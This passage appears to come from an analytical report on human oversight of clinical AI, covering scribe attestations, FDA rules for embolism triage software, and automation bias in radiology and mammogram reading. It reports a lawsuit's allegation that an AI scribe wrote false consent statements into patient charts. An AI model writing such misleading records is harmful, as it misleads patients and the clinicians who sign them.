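Making the attestation more laborious could slow the habit, but doctors will tolerate only so much. They can buy scribes outside the approved list, so a doctor who finds the approved products irritating can switch to one that requires no attestation. Falk warned more generally that a lack of formal governance would push clinicians back towards unmanaged use of consumer tools.

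A simple click to attest is probably worth having if it comes when the note becomes final. It could catch some interrupted reviews and would give investigators a specific claim to test. But it would not show that drafts with errors no longer get through, and it would not justify cutting back other checks. Attestations that require more from the doctor, such as confirming particular facts, need separate testing.

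### The consent statement in the Sharp HealthCare lawsuit

An attestation is worthless if the software writes it. A lawsuit in California concerns a similar kind of statement. Jose Saucedo, a patient of Sharp HealthCare in San Diego, filed a proposed class action in San Diego County Superior Court in late November 2025. His lawyers allege that a Sharp clinic used Abridge's scribe to record his appointment in July 2025 without asking for his consent. California law requires everyone in a confidential conversation to consent before anyone records it.

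Saucedo says he discovered the recording when he read his notes, which stated that patients "were advised" of it and "consented" (de Marco, 2025, *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*). The suit claims that Abridge inserted such statements into charts automatically, even when no conversation about consent had taken place. It estimates that the clinics may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. It seeks damages, corrections to medical records and an order to stop Sharp using the tool without proper consent.

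These are allegations, and Sharp has declined to comment. In May, the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) still listed the case among those to follow, along with another California suit over ambient recording. No court appears to have ruled on the claims since. It is unclear whether the language model wrote the disputed sentence or a template added it to every note.

If the sentence came from a template, it would appear whenever the clinic used the scribe, whether or not anyone had asked the patient, so it would not be evidence of consent in a particular visit. A sentence written by a language model would be hardly more reliable, because a doctor should ask for consent before she starts recording. The recording the scribe works from may therefore not include the patient's answer.

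If the allegations are true and the clinician signed the note unchanged, she approved a false statement about her own conduct. She was better placed than the software to catch the error, and it would have been unusually easy to catch because she only had to remember whether she had asked.

A statement that the doctor has reviewed the note is also about her own conduct, and the scribe is even less able to verify it, because the review hasn't happened when the software writes the draft. If the draft includes "I have reviewed this note for accuracy", that sentence is false when written and stays false unless she reviews the note. A doctor who signs notes without reading them would sign the attestation unread too.

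The auditor's proposal avoids this problem only if vendors build it carefully. The scribe can display the request for attestation and log the doctor's answer, but it should not write the statement into the draft or tick the box in advance. The doctor should have to answer after her last change to the text, so that her statement applies to the version that enters the record.

The evidence behind such a statement can also disappear quickly, as Saucedo's case shows. According to the lawsuit, the clinic apologised, acknowledged the recording and told him that the file could stay on the vendor's servers for about a month before deletion. After that, the note would have been the main record left of what was said in the room.

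## AI triage of scans for pulmonary embolism

Because hospitals keep the scans, missed findings ought to be easier to count in imaging than in notes.

Triage software looks for urgent findings such as pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lungs. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) cites estimates that pulmonary embolism kills 60,000 to 100,000 Americans a year. More than 30% of untreated patients die, compared with fewer than 10% of treated patients. A radiologist checks hundreds of images from a chest CT scan for clots. An injected dye makes the arteries appear bright white in the images, and a clot appears as a dark gap.

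### What triage software may show

The FDA has a device class for software that flags urgent scans, under 21 CFR 892.2080. It created the class in February 2018 at one company's request and added it to the federal code two years later (FDA, 2020). The class also covers software for conditions other than pulmonary embolism, such as CuraRad-ICH, which looks for bleeding in the brain and which the FDA cleared in April 2020.

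Under the regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, the software notifies a list of clinicians that a time-sensitive scan is ready for review. It doesn't mark or highlight the original image, and it doesn't take any scan out of the queue. FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. A radiologist who opens a flagged scan therefore knows that the software detected a possible embolism but has to look for it herself.

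The radiologist also has to read the scans that the software does not flag. The software runs alongside the standard of care, which "remains the default option for all cases" and here means a full reading by a radiologist. A missing flag is not a negative result, because the software may have missed a clot and does not check for other causes of breathlessness, such as pneumonia. Software that determines whether a human reads a scan falls outside this class.

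The regulation governs the product, though, so a radiologist who skims unflagged scans doesn't breach it. The maker must test the algorithm by itself and show that it provides effective triage, for instance by shortening the time until a clinician looks at the flagged images. The label must describe situations in which the software may fail. The regulation doesn't specifically require a test of whether radiologists miss more on scans that the software leaves unflagged.

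### The FDA's decisions in 2026

In October 2025 the Australian company Harrison.ai asked the FDA to relax its review of triage software and three other kinds of radiology AI. These products go through the 510(k) process, in which a maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Under the proposal, a company with clearance for one product could have released others of the same type without FDA review if it met conditions such as monitoring them in use.

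The FDA had received more than 45 comments by the end of February, most of them opposing the exemption, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*. RSNA, a radiologists' society, objected that the exemption would cover entirely new products as well as updates. The FDA refused the request on 1 April. 康 (2026) reported in *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批* that a final order published on 17 September keeps the 510(k) requirement for all four kinds of software.

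One argument in the petition was that radiologists would readily notice unsafe changes in the software because they look at the images themselves. Carey's *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments* reports that the FDA rejected this argument. The agency replied that the correct diagnosis for an individual patient may not be known until after the software's output has led to a misdiagnosis. It therefore declined to treat the radiologist's reading as a replacement for testing the product.

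The agency had practical reasons for caution. It had first put on hold every application for one type of detection software that it cleared over several years, each time partly because of problems with performance testing or results. Many of the applicants already had clearance for a similar product.

In June the FDA (2026) also created a separate class for machine-learning software that takes measurements from images, but that order doesn't concern triage. The rules for triage software seem not to have changed during the year.

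### A queue of 100 scans

Suppose 100 scans are waiting for one radiologist, who takes five minutes to read each. Ten of them contain an embolism. The software has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags nine of the ten embolisms and nine of the 90 clear scans. The radiologist reads the 18 flagged scans first.

| | Scans | With an embolism | Average time until she finishes the scan |
|---|---|---|---|
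| No triage, random order | 100 | 10 | 252.5 minutes |
| Flagged | 18 | 9 | 47.5 minutes |
| Unflagged | 82 | 1 | 297.5 minutes |

The averages come from places in the queue. Flagged scans occupy places 1 to 18, so their average place is 9.5, and 9.5 times five minutes is 47.5 minutes. Unflagged scans occupy places 19 to 100, so their average place is 59.5.

Nine of the ten patients with an embolism get their diagnosis more than three hours sooner. The tenth, whose embolism the software missed, waits 45 minutes longer on average than she would have in a random queue. The average wait across all ten falls from 252.5 minutes to 72.5. The radiologist still spends 500 minutes reading the scans.

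In a real hospital, new scans keep arriving, and each new flagged scan goes ahead of every unflagged one, so a patient whose embolism the AI missed can move back in the queue repeatedly.

As with the head scans, triage also makes the radiologist expect fewer embolisms in unflagged scans. Half of the flagged scans show an embolism, but she then spends almost seven hours reading 82 unflagged scans, only one of which does.

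It is partly reasonable for a radiologist to expect fewer embolisms in unflagged scans. If a faint dark speck is three times as common in scans with an embolism as in scans without, seeing one in the original queue would raise the chance of an embolism from 10% to 25%. In an unflagged scan, it would raise the chance from 1.2% to only 3.6%, so she has good reason to dismiss more specks.

That calculation assumes the software misses embolisms at random, but it probably misses faint ones more often. If the speck is nine times as common in embolisms the software misses as in clear scans, the chance of an embolism is 10%, almost three times what she would assume. The scans on which the software is least reliable may well be the hardest for her too.

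### One health system's rollout

Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied what happened when a large academic health system introduced AI for pulmonary embolism. They examined 117,063 scans ordered for suspected embolism, from 84,640 patients at eight sites between 2012 and 2024. The sites started using the software at different times between August 2019 and July 2022, beginning with the three largest. The researchers extracted each radiologist's diagnosis from the written report and had the AI's result for 53,880 scans.

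When the software detected an embolism, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed a bright orange alert with a preview of the key image and a heat map over the suspicious area. When it detected none, the scan kept its place and got a grey indicator to show radiologists the negative result.

The heat map shows radiologists where to look, which seems to be more than the triage class allows. The study doesn't name the product or its device class. The maker may have obtained a different clearance, or the FDA may have treated the preview as separate from the original image. Either way, these radiologists had more help with flagged scans than the regulation's wording suggests.

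The software hardly changed which scans radiologists opened first. For the median radiologist, 99.7% of alerts arrived after the scan was open, so the AI acted as a second opinion during the reading. That may be better for independent judgement, because the radiologist has at least started reading the scan before seeing the alert. But the median time from alert to signature was about nine minutes, which leaves plenty of time for the alert to influence the report.

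The 99.7% figure warrants some caution. It comes from 148 radiologists who received an average of 702 notifications each, or about 104,000 in total, but the software flagged only about 5,700 scans for embolism. The count must include repeated notifications or ones about something else.

### How often radiologists disagreed with the AI

The percentages in the study give roughly these counts for the 53,880 scans with an AI answer.

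| | AI flagged | AI did not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist reported an embolism | 4,806 | 846 | 5,652 |
| Radiologist reported none | 938 | 47,290 | 48,228 |
| Total | 5,744 | 48,136 | 53,880 |

Radiologists reported 846 embolisms that the software had not flagged, about one in seven of all the embolisms they reported. They may have been wrong about some of these, but the number is a strong reason to read unflagged scans in full. Radiologists reported an embolism in one of every 57 unflagged scans, so such findings were rare, much as in the invented queue.

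Radiologists rejected 16% of the flags and disagreed with 1.8% of the unflagged results. (The study's headline figures, 84% agreement with positive results and 97% with negative ones, weight each radiologist equally.) Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues conclude that radiologists accept the AI's negative results more readily than its positive ones. The gap between the two rates doesn't establish this, because most scans are negative, so a negative result is usually right. In the invented queue, a perfect radiologist, with no bias towards either kind of result, would reject half of the flags and disagree with only 1.2% of the unflagged results.

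In the first year after the rollout, radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's flags. By the second year they rejected about 12%, and the rate then roughly levelled off. Disagreement with unflagged results stayed at 2% to 3% throughout.

In the fifth year, the median radiologist rejected none of the flags, while radiologists near the top of the range still rejected about half. Some of this difference is probably due to chance, because the median radiologist read only 5.4 of these scans a month, or about seven flagged scans a year. A radiologist who would reject 16% of flags in the long run has a 30% probability of rejecting none of seven.

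Radiologists who moved the cursor over only 8% of the alerts rejected 19% of flags, as did those who moved it over 45%. The study suggests that the first group ignored the software, while the second examined its evidence and found fault with it. This is plausible, but the system's logs recorded every one of these interactions as lasting exactly one minute, so a careful look and an accidental mouse movement appear the same in them.

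Radiologists rejected a slightly smaller share of flags at night (15.4%) than during the day (18.5%), a difference well within the range of chance. Female radiologists rejected a smaller share than male radiologists (11.6% against 18.0%), but the study made so many comparisons that one such difference could easily be a coincidence.

### Learning or automation bias

The fall from 30% to 12% is ambiguous in the same way as the drop in editing among experienced scribe users. Radiologists may have learned from patients' outcomes that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues raise both possibilities without choosing between them, and add that fear of liability may have pushed radiologists towards agreement, since rejecting a correct flag looks bad in court. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* also warns that an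 expert's early distrust of AI can turn into automation bias as the software becomes familiar.

A fall in the rejection rate doesn't by itself show whether radiologists are judging the AI's flags better or worse. Suppose the AI flags 100 scans each year, and radiologists reject 30 of the flags in the first year and 12 in a later year. If ten flags each year are false, the radiologists dismissed at least 20 real embolisms in the first year and at most 12 in the later one. If 30 are false, they may have made no mistakes in the first year, but they accepted at least 18 false flags in the later one, and those patients may take blood thinners for clots they don't have.

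To tell learning from automation bias, a hospital needs to know which flags were correct. It could ask independent radiologists to reread a random sample of flagged scans from the first year and from later years, without seeing the AI's answer or the original report. If the original radiologists had learned, they would have rejected fewer correct flags over time and kept rejecting false flags as often as before. If they had developed automation bias, they would have accepted a growing share of the false flags.

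The hospital could also hide the AI's answer on randomly chosen scans until the radiologist had recorded her own. She would then see the AI's answer before signing, so patients would still benefit from it. If her unaided answers became less accurate over the years, that would probably mean she had come to depend on the AI.

A third explanation is that the flags themselves changed. For example, the maker may have reduced the false alarms, or the sites that joined later may have had different patients. The study describes the core functionality as consistent but does not report a flag rate for each year. Overall, the software flagged 10.7% of scans. If that share had been constant, the drop in rejections would have raised the proportion of scans with a reported embolism by almost two percentage points, from about 10% to 12%. The study found no discernible change in that proportion, although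 the monthly figures varied between 7% and 14%, which could hide a change of that size.

Later scans of the same patients are a weak substitute for an independent reading. Among patients scanned again within 30 days after the radiologist rejected the AI's flag, the radiologist and the AI both found an embolism in 31%. Where the radiologist had reported an embolism that the AI hadn't flagged, both found no embolism on 54% of the later scans. The groups were probably very small, about 26 and 48 patients judging by the percentages. A clot can also dissolve with treatment or form after the first scan, so the second scan doesn't show whether the radiologist or the AI was right about the first.

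### Time to diagnosis, workload and deaths

AI triage apparently didn't speed up the diagnosis of embolisms at this health system. The average time from ordering a scan to diagnosis was 3.57 hours before the rollout and 3.72 hours after it. For scans with a reported embolism, it rose from 3.23 to 3.61 hours. These patients got their results 23 minutes sooner than patients without an embolism before the rollout, but only about seven minutes sooner afterwards.

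Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues describe the overall time as stable and suggest that radiologists were spending longer on flagged scans. But that time is measured from when a doctor orders the scan, so it includes the wait for the scanner, which can easily outweigh a few minutes of reading. The share of scans from emergency departments also rose from 56% to 75%. The safest conclusion is that the study found no gain in speed, as one would expect if nearly all the alerts came after the radiologist had opened the scan.

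Other hospitals have had mixed results. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes one where the average time to a report on scans with an embolism fell from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes after AI began to reorder the queue. Another hospital found no improvement in reporting times nine months after installing its software, according to the rollout study's survey of earlier work.

The number of these scans that each radiologist read per month almost doubled, from 5.3 to 10.4, which the study presents as a possible gain in productivity. But this increase could have happened without the AI making anyone faster. At five minutes each, the extra five scans would take 25 minutes a month, and radiologists read many other kinds of scan. The hospitals' monthly volume had also roughly tripled between 2013 and 2020, mostly before the software arrived, and fewer radiologists signed these scans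 afterwards.

The share of patients who died within 30 days rose from 4.34% to 5.13% in the study's table, which doesn't support the claim of "no change in patient mortality" in its summary for that period. The difference of 0.79 percentage points has a standard error of 0.15, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Mortality at 90 days also rose, from 7.05% to 7.73%, but the difference at one year was small enough to be chance.

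The mortality figures show neither that the software caused deaths nor that it is safe. The comparison doesn't adjust for how ill the patients were, and the later period includes the COVID-19 pandemic and a larger share of patients who came through emergency departments.

Even a well-adjusted comparison would probably fail to detect extra deaths from embolisms that radiologists overlooked because of the software. About 12% of the patients had an embolism. Suppose the software caused radiologists to overlook an extra one in 20 of those, and each missed embolism raised the patient's risk of death by 20 percentage points. About 50 more of the 42,000 patients in the later period would die, but overall mortality would rise by only 0.12 percentage points, less than the standard error.

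### Embolisms that both the AI and the radiologist miss

The rollout data do not show how many embolisms both the software and the radiologist missed, which is the most important number for judging the review of unflagged scans. Both called 47,290 scans clear, and the study had no independent reading of those scans to check whether both were wrong.

The table shows how many there could be, assuming that the 846 embolisms radiologists reported on unflagged scans were all real.

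| Share of embolisms on unflagged scans that radiologists missed | Embolisms that both missed | Expected number in a rereading of 1,000 agreed-clear scans |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94 | 2 |
| 20% | 212 | 4 or 5 |
| 50% | 846 | 18 |

Radiologists agree with the AI on 98.2% of unflagged scans in every row, so a hospital that monitors only agreement can't tell which row describes it.

The steady 2% to 3% disagreement over five years is a little more informative. If radiologists had gradually stopped searching unflagged scans, they should have reported fewer embolisms on them over time, and the average rate shows little sign of that. But a decline from 2.5% to 2% would be hard to see on a graph, even though it would mean a fifth fewer of these diagnoses. The median radiologist's rate did fall, but better software would also lower the rate by leaving fewer embolisms for radiologists to find.

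Radiologists also miss embolisms without AI, so a count of embolisms missed by both the software and the radiologist wouldn't alone show that the grey indicator had made anyone less careful. To test this, a hospital could run its current software on archived scans from before the rollout and select those it doesn't flag. Independent radiologists would then reread a sample of these and a sample of unflagged scans from after the rollout. The original radiologists had no AI for the older scans, so a higher miss rate on the newer ones would suggest that the absence of a flag had affected their reading. Eye-tracking could show whether radiologists search unflagged scans less thoroughly.

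Such a study would take a lot of work because the misses are rare. At the 20% rate in the table, radiologists would have to reread 10,000 of the newer scans to find about 45 missed embolisms. That would take more than 800 hours at five minutes per scan.

A smaller check could start with patients who were scanned again within 30 days after both the AI and the radiologist had found no embolism. In 13% of them, roughly 140 patients, the AI, the radiologist or both found an embolism on the second scan. Many of these patients will have developed a new clot between scans, and some of the second results will be false alarms. But one radiologist could reread all 140 original scans in about 12 hours to see how many of the clots were already there.

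## Wrong AI suggestions in mammogram reading

Nobody reread the scans in the embolism rollout, so nobody knows how many clots the software and the radiologists both missed. Researchers who study mammograms (breast X-rays) can avoid this problem by using old cases, where a laboratory has already confirmed the cancers and years of follow-up show which women were healthy. They can then pick cases that an AI gets wrong and see how people read them with and without its help.

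The main decision in breast screening is whether to recall a woman for more tests. Sensitivity and specificity here measure the reader's recalls rather than the AI's marks. The AI gives a false negative when it fails to mark a cancer and a false positive when it marks something harmless.

### Ten NHS readers and 60 mammograms

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The journal Radiology published the full study in July. The readers first interpreted 60 cases without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which scores suspicious areas from 0 to 100. In this experiment it marked every area that scored 10 or more. Cameras tracked the readers' eyes.

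The researchers deliberately chose many cases that the AI got wrong. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 women without cancer.

| Cases | Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 cancers the AI missed | Median sensitivity | 71% | 39% |
| 14 women without cancer whom the AI marked | Median specificity | 21% | 39% |

The median reader recalled ten of the 14 missed cancers when working alone and five or six with the AI on.

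The second row is harder to explain because readers recalled fewer healthy women. If they had simply followed the AI, its false alarms should have made them recall more.

The scores may be part of the reason. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows a normal mammogram on which the AI placed three marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it. Readers may well find a score of 35 out of 100 reassuring. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) used the same company's software with a threshold of 40, chosen to match the specificity of an average screening radiologist. At that threshold, the AI would have correctly classed this mammogram as negative.

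The readers may also have become less willing to recall anyone in the second round. Working alone, they had recalled 79% of these 14 healthy women, and recalling fewer women overall would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Since all the readers used the AI second and none reread the cases without it, the experiment can't rule this out. But recalls fell by 32 percentage points among the women whose cancers the AI missed and by only 18 among the healthy women it marked. The AI's failure to mark those cancers therefore probably reduced recalls further, though there were only 14 cases of each kind.

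### What the eye-tracking adds

A fixation is a moment when the eye rests on one spot. On the cancers that the AI missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the false-positive cases, fixations were slightly shorter with AI, at 0.54 seconds compared with 0.56 without.

Press accounts disagree about the second result. AuntMinnie attributes the shorter fixations to the missed cancers, as does the breast radiologist Filippo Pesapane, who writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that readers spent less time looking at the cases that contained cancer. The research team's abstract links the shorter fixations to the false positives. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, agrees with the abstract but gives the figures as 54 and 56 seconds. Shorter fixations on missed cancers would suggest that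 readers gave the tumours less thought, but the abstract supports only the claim that they paused less often.

That change was also small, 13 fixations instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. The missing fixation might sometimes have landed on the tumour, but it seems unlikely to explain why the median reader lost four or five cancers out of 14. Readers probably looked at some of the tumours and dismissed them.

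Researchers who study visual search distinguish between never looking at a lesion, looking too briefly to recognise it, and looking at it properly but judging it harmless. The number of fixations per second can't show which of these happened. Hall quotes Taib and colleagues as saying that reduced search effort led to undetected lesions, which is a stronger claim than the fixation rates support. Taib and colleagues also found no change in fixations when the AI was right, which counts against the idea that readers were just hurrying through the second round.

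### Experience as a defence

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects radiologists from wrong AI suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast findings that helps doctors decide what to do next. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

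| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years in the job, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the AI suggested the wrong category, they resisted it about twice as well as the others, but they still gave a wrong category more often than the right one.

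The radiologists never rated the mammograms without suggestions, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. If a group would have rated 60% correctly unaided, right suggestions raised its accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by 15 to 40, depending on the group's experience. The harm to patients is also less clear than in the NHS experiment, because some ratings that are off by one category would not change the woman's care.

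Experience helped when the suggested category was too high. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists scored 4.0 on the study's measure of bias, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. This fits the NHS results, in which experienced readers coped well with false marks but badly with missing ones. A reader can use her experience to judge a harmless spot that the AI has marked, but nothing on the screen prompts her to use it when the AI misses a tumour.

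A smaller experiment also found that experience only partly protects readers from wrong AI suggestions. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists each read 200 mammograms, and the researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category. The least experienced readers made biased decisions in 41.7% of the altered cases, which fell to 20.0% when they also saw heat maps of the areas that had influenced the AI. Even with the heat maps, the most experienced readers went wrong in about one in six altered cases. Each experience group had only two people. The heat maps always came last, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

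### When the AI draws attention to the right place

AI can also improve mammogram reading, and eye-tracking suggests that it does so by redirecting attention in much the same way. In a 2025 study by Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 breast screening radiologists from ten institutions read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer. The radiologists had 4 to 32 years of experience and used Transpara, a different product from the one in the NHS experiment.

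The radiologists' accuracy rose from 0.93 to 0.97 with AI. This measure is the probability that a reader rates a random cancer case as more suspicious than a random healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Across 900 readings of cancers, the radiologists caught 785 with AI and 735 without. That gain of about 5.5 percentage points narrowly missed statistical significance, and specificity hardly changed.

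With AI, radiologists looked at the area around the tumour for 5.4 seconds instead of 4.4, and their fixations covered 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%. This helps when the cancer is under the AI's mark, but a cancer elsewhere gets less attention. The averages don't show how readers did on the cancers that the AI missed, which Taib and colleagues set out to measure.

Gommers says in RSNA's *AI Helps Radiologists Spot More Lesions in Mammograms* (2025) that low AI scores probably reassured radiologists and helped them move quickly through clearly normal cases. She considers the risk from wrong suggestions relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. That is reasonable for the average case, but a low score on a mammogram with cancer would reassure the radiologist just as much.

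AI marks don't always narrow a reader's search. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer and looked at more of the lungs when the software showed its marks. The effect on gaze therefore probably depends on the task and the display.

### The trade-off for 1,000 cancers

Suppose 1,000 women with cancer attend screening and the AI misses 100 of the cancers. At the rates in the NHS experiment, readers would find 71 of those 100 without AI and 39 with it, a loss of 32. To make up for that, readers would have to find 32 more of the other 900 cancers with AI than without it, a gain of about 3.6 percentage points.

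If the AI misses a share *m* of cancers, the gain needed on the rest is 32 × *m* / (1 − *m*) percentage points, which rises quickly as *m* increases.

| Cancers the AI misses, per 1,000 | Detections lost | Gain needed on the other cancers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16 | 1.7 points |
| 100 | 32 | 3.6 points |
| 200 | 64 | 8.0 points |
| 310 | 99 | 14.4 points |

The last row matches the software in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, which missed 118 of 379 cancers at its threshold of 40. A lower threshold would reduce misses but put more marks on the screen. In the NHS experiment, the median reading time was 25 seconds with no marks and 34 seconds with four or more. Taib and colleagues want vendors to reduce false negatives without adding marks, which would take a better algorithm rather than a new threshold.

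The AI can also add only the detections that readers would otherwise miss. If readers would already find 98% of the 900 cancers that the AI marks, it can add at most 18 detections, which is too few to make up for the 32.

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues had three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer, first without AI and then with it six weeks later. Two of them read each mammogram, and if either saw something suspicious, two radiologists discussed whether to recall the woman. With AI, they found 16 cancers they had previously missed, but missed 39 they had previously found. The net loss was 23 cancers out of 379, or about 61 per thousand. If all 39 were among the 118 cancers that the AI missed, the readers lost 33% of those, close to the 32 points in the NHS experiment.

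With AI, the radiologists also recalled fewer healthy women, 53 instead of 124, which spares women anxiety and more tests. But other radiologists who read the same mammograms in ordinary screening had recalled only six of these healthy women, so a working programme would have little room for such an improvement.

Most of the reversals involved doubtful cases. The radiologists graded their suspicion from 1 to 5. After seeing the AI's output, they dropped 30% to 48% of the recalls they had graded 3, but only seven of the 156 they had graded 4 or 5. Detections of invasive cancers up to 15 millimetres fell from 134 to 119, while detections of larger ones fell from 134 to 128. The greater loss of small tumours is worrying because screening exists largely to find cancers while they are small.

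Gommers and colleagues found a net gain, while Al-Bazzaz and colleagues found a net loss. The studies used different products, and their readers had different baseline performance. The radiologists in Al-Bazzaz's study recalled a third of the healthy women when they read without AI, and the AI, which the researchers had calibrated for ordinary screening, led them to recall fewer women, both with and without cancer.

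### Why the figures may not transfer

The 32-point loss was measured with ten readers and 14 cancers. To offset the loss, the AI would need to add 1.7 points on the other 900 cancers if the true loss were 15 points, and five points if it were 45.

The readers also behaved differently from readers in a clinic. No screening programme could recall 79% of healthy women, even among difficult cases. Al-Bazzaz's radiologists found 81% of the cancers without AI, compared with 61% for the original screeners. The researchers suspect that the radiologists gradually realised how common cancer was in the test. Readers in ordinary screening might therefore find fewer than 71% of the cancers that an AI misses, so they would have fewer detections to lose by following its wrong suggestions.

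The rarity of cancer could make things worse. Diagnostic Imaging (2025) quotes an editorial by Jeremy Wolfe, who puts the prevalence of cancer in North American screening at about 0.4% and warns that prevalence strongly affects how people search. At that rate, an AI that misses 10% of cancers would miss one in every 2,500 mammograms, and a reader who sees 5,000 mammograms a year would meet two such cases. Readers in the NHS experiment met 14 in 60, which gave them far more reason to doubt the software.

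The readers in that experiment had little experience with AI. With practice they might learn where the product fails, or trust it more, as the radiologists in the embolism rollout may have done. In an editorial that Hall quotes, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist in Vienna, warns that radiologists who are used to an AI that performs well may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

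Taib and colleagues also tested one company's product at one threshold, in what they call a pilot study. Their figures are good evidence that an AI's misses can lead readers to miss cancers, but a poor basis for estimating how many cancers a screening programme would miss. The overall effect of AI can still be favourable. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which screening had a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it.

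### What a signature can prove about the search

AI can draw a careful, experienced reader's attention away from a tumour without her noticing. She could still truthfully sign a statement that she examined every image, so the statement would not reveal the problem. A log of reading times might not reveal it either. In the study by Gommers and colleagues, radiologists looked at less of the breast with AI, but their average reading time did not clearly change.

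Both Dratsch and Gommers suggest making readers feel accountable for their own decisions. Neither study tested this, though it might well discourage a tired reader from rushing. Accountability gives her a reason to search harder but doesn't show her where the AI has failed. Changing what she sees, for example by showing the marks only after a first search, as in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, addresses that problem more directly.

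A second signature may add less protection than it appears to. In Al-Bazzaz's study, radiologists worked in pairs, and the second reader did not know what the first had decided. They still missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI. Both readers had seen the same AI output, and if neither considered a mammogram suspicious, nobody discussed it.

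## Breast screening and chest X-rays with fewer human readers

Many screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. Researchers in Sweden tested whether AI could identify which mammograms need only one reader.

### One reader or two

The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) took place within Sweden's public screening programme, which invites most women every 18 months to two years. Its final results appeared in the Lancet in January 2026 (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. After 19 exclusions, the AI group had 53,043 women and the standard group 52,872 (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography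 Screening*).

In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and helped radiologists find suspicious areas. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms in the AI group went to a single reader and that workload fell by 44.3%. The workload figure seems to measure readings rather than hours. If 90 of every 100 mammograms are read once and ten are read twice, they need 110 readings, which is 45% fewer than the 200 needed to read them all twice.

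The trial team published its results in stages. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the interim figures for the first 80,033 women. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, written by an expert panel, gives the later detection rates.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, interim | 6.1 | 5.1 |
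| Women recalled, interim | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False positives, interim | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women, later analysis | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

### Interval cancers and non-inferiority

Detecting more cancers is not always an improvement, because some tumours grow too slowly ever to harm the woman. The number of interval cancers is a better measure of what screening misses. Doctors diagnose these cancers after a screening that did not detect them and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some were too small to see on the mammogram, and readers missed others that were visible. If a single reader with AI missed more fast-growing tumours than two readers without it, there should be more interval cancers.

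MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The AI group's rate of interval cancers was 0.88 times the standard group's (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). AI-supported screening passed narrowly because the interval's upper limit, 1.18, was below 1.20. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% fall in the rate to an 18% rise.

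AusDoc's headline, that AI cuts interval cancers by 12%, is therefore too strong. The rates work out at about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, and a difference of 11 could easily be due to chance. The differences in large interval cancers (38 against 48) and in those outside the slowest-growing subtype (43 against 59) could easily be due to chance too.

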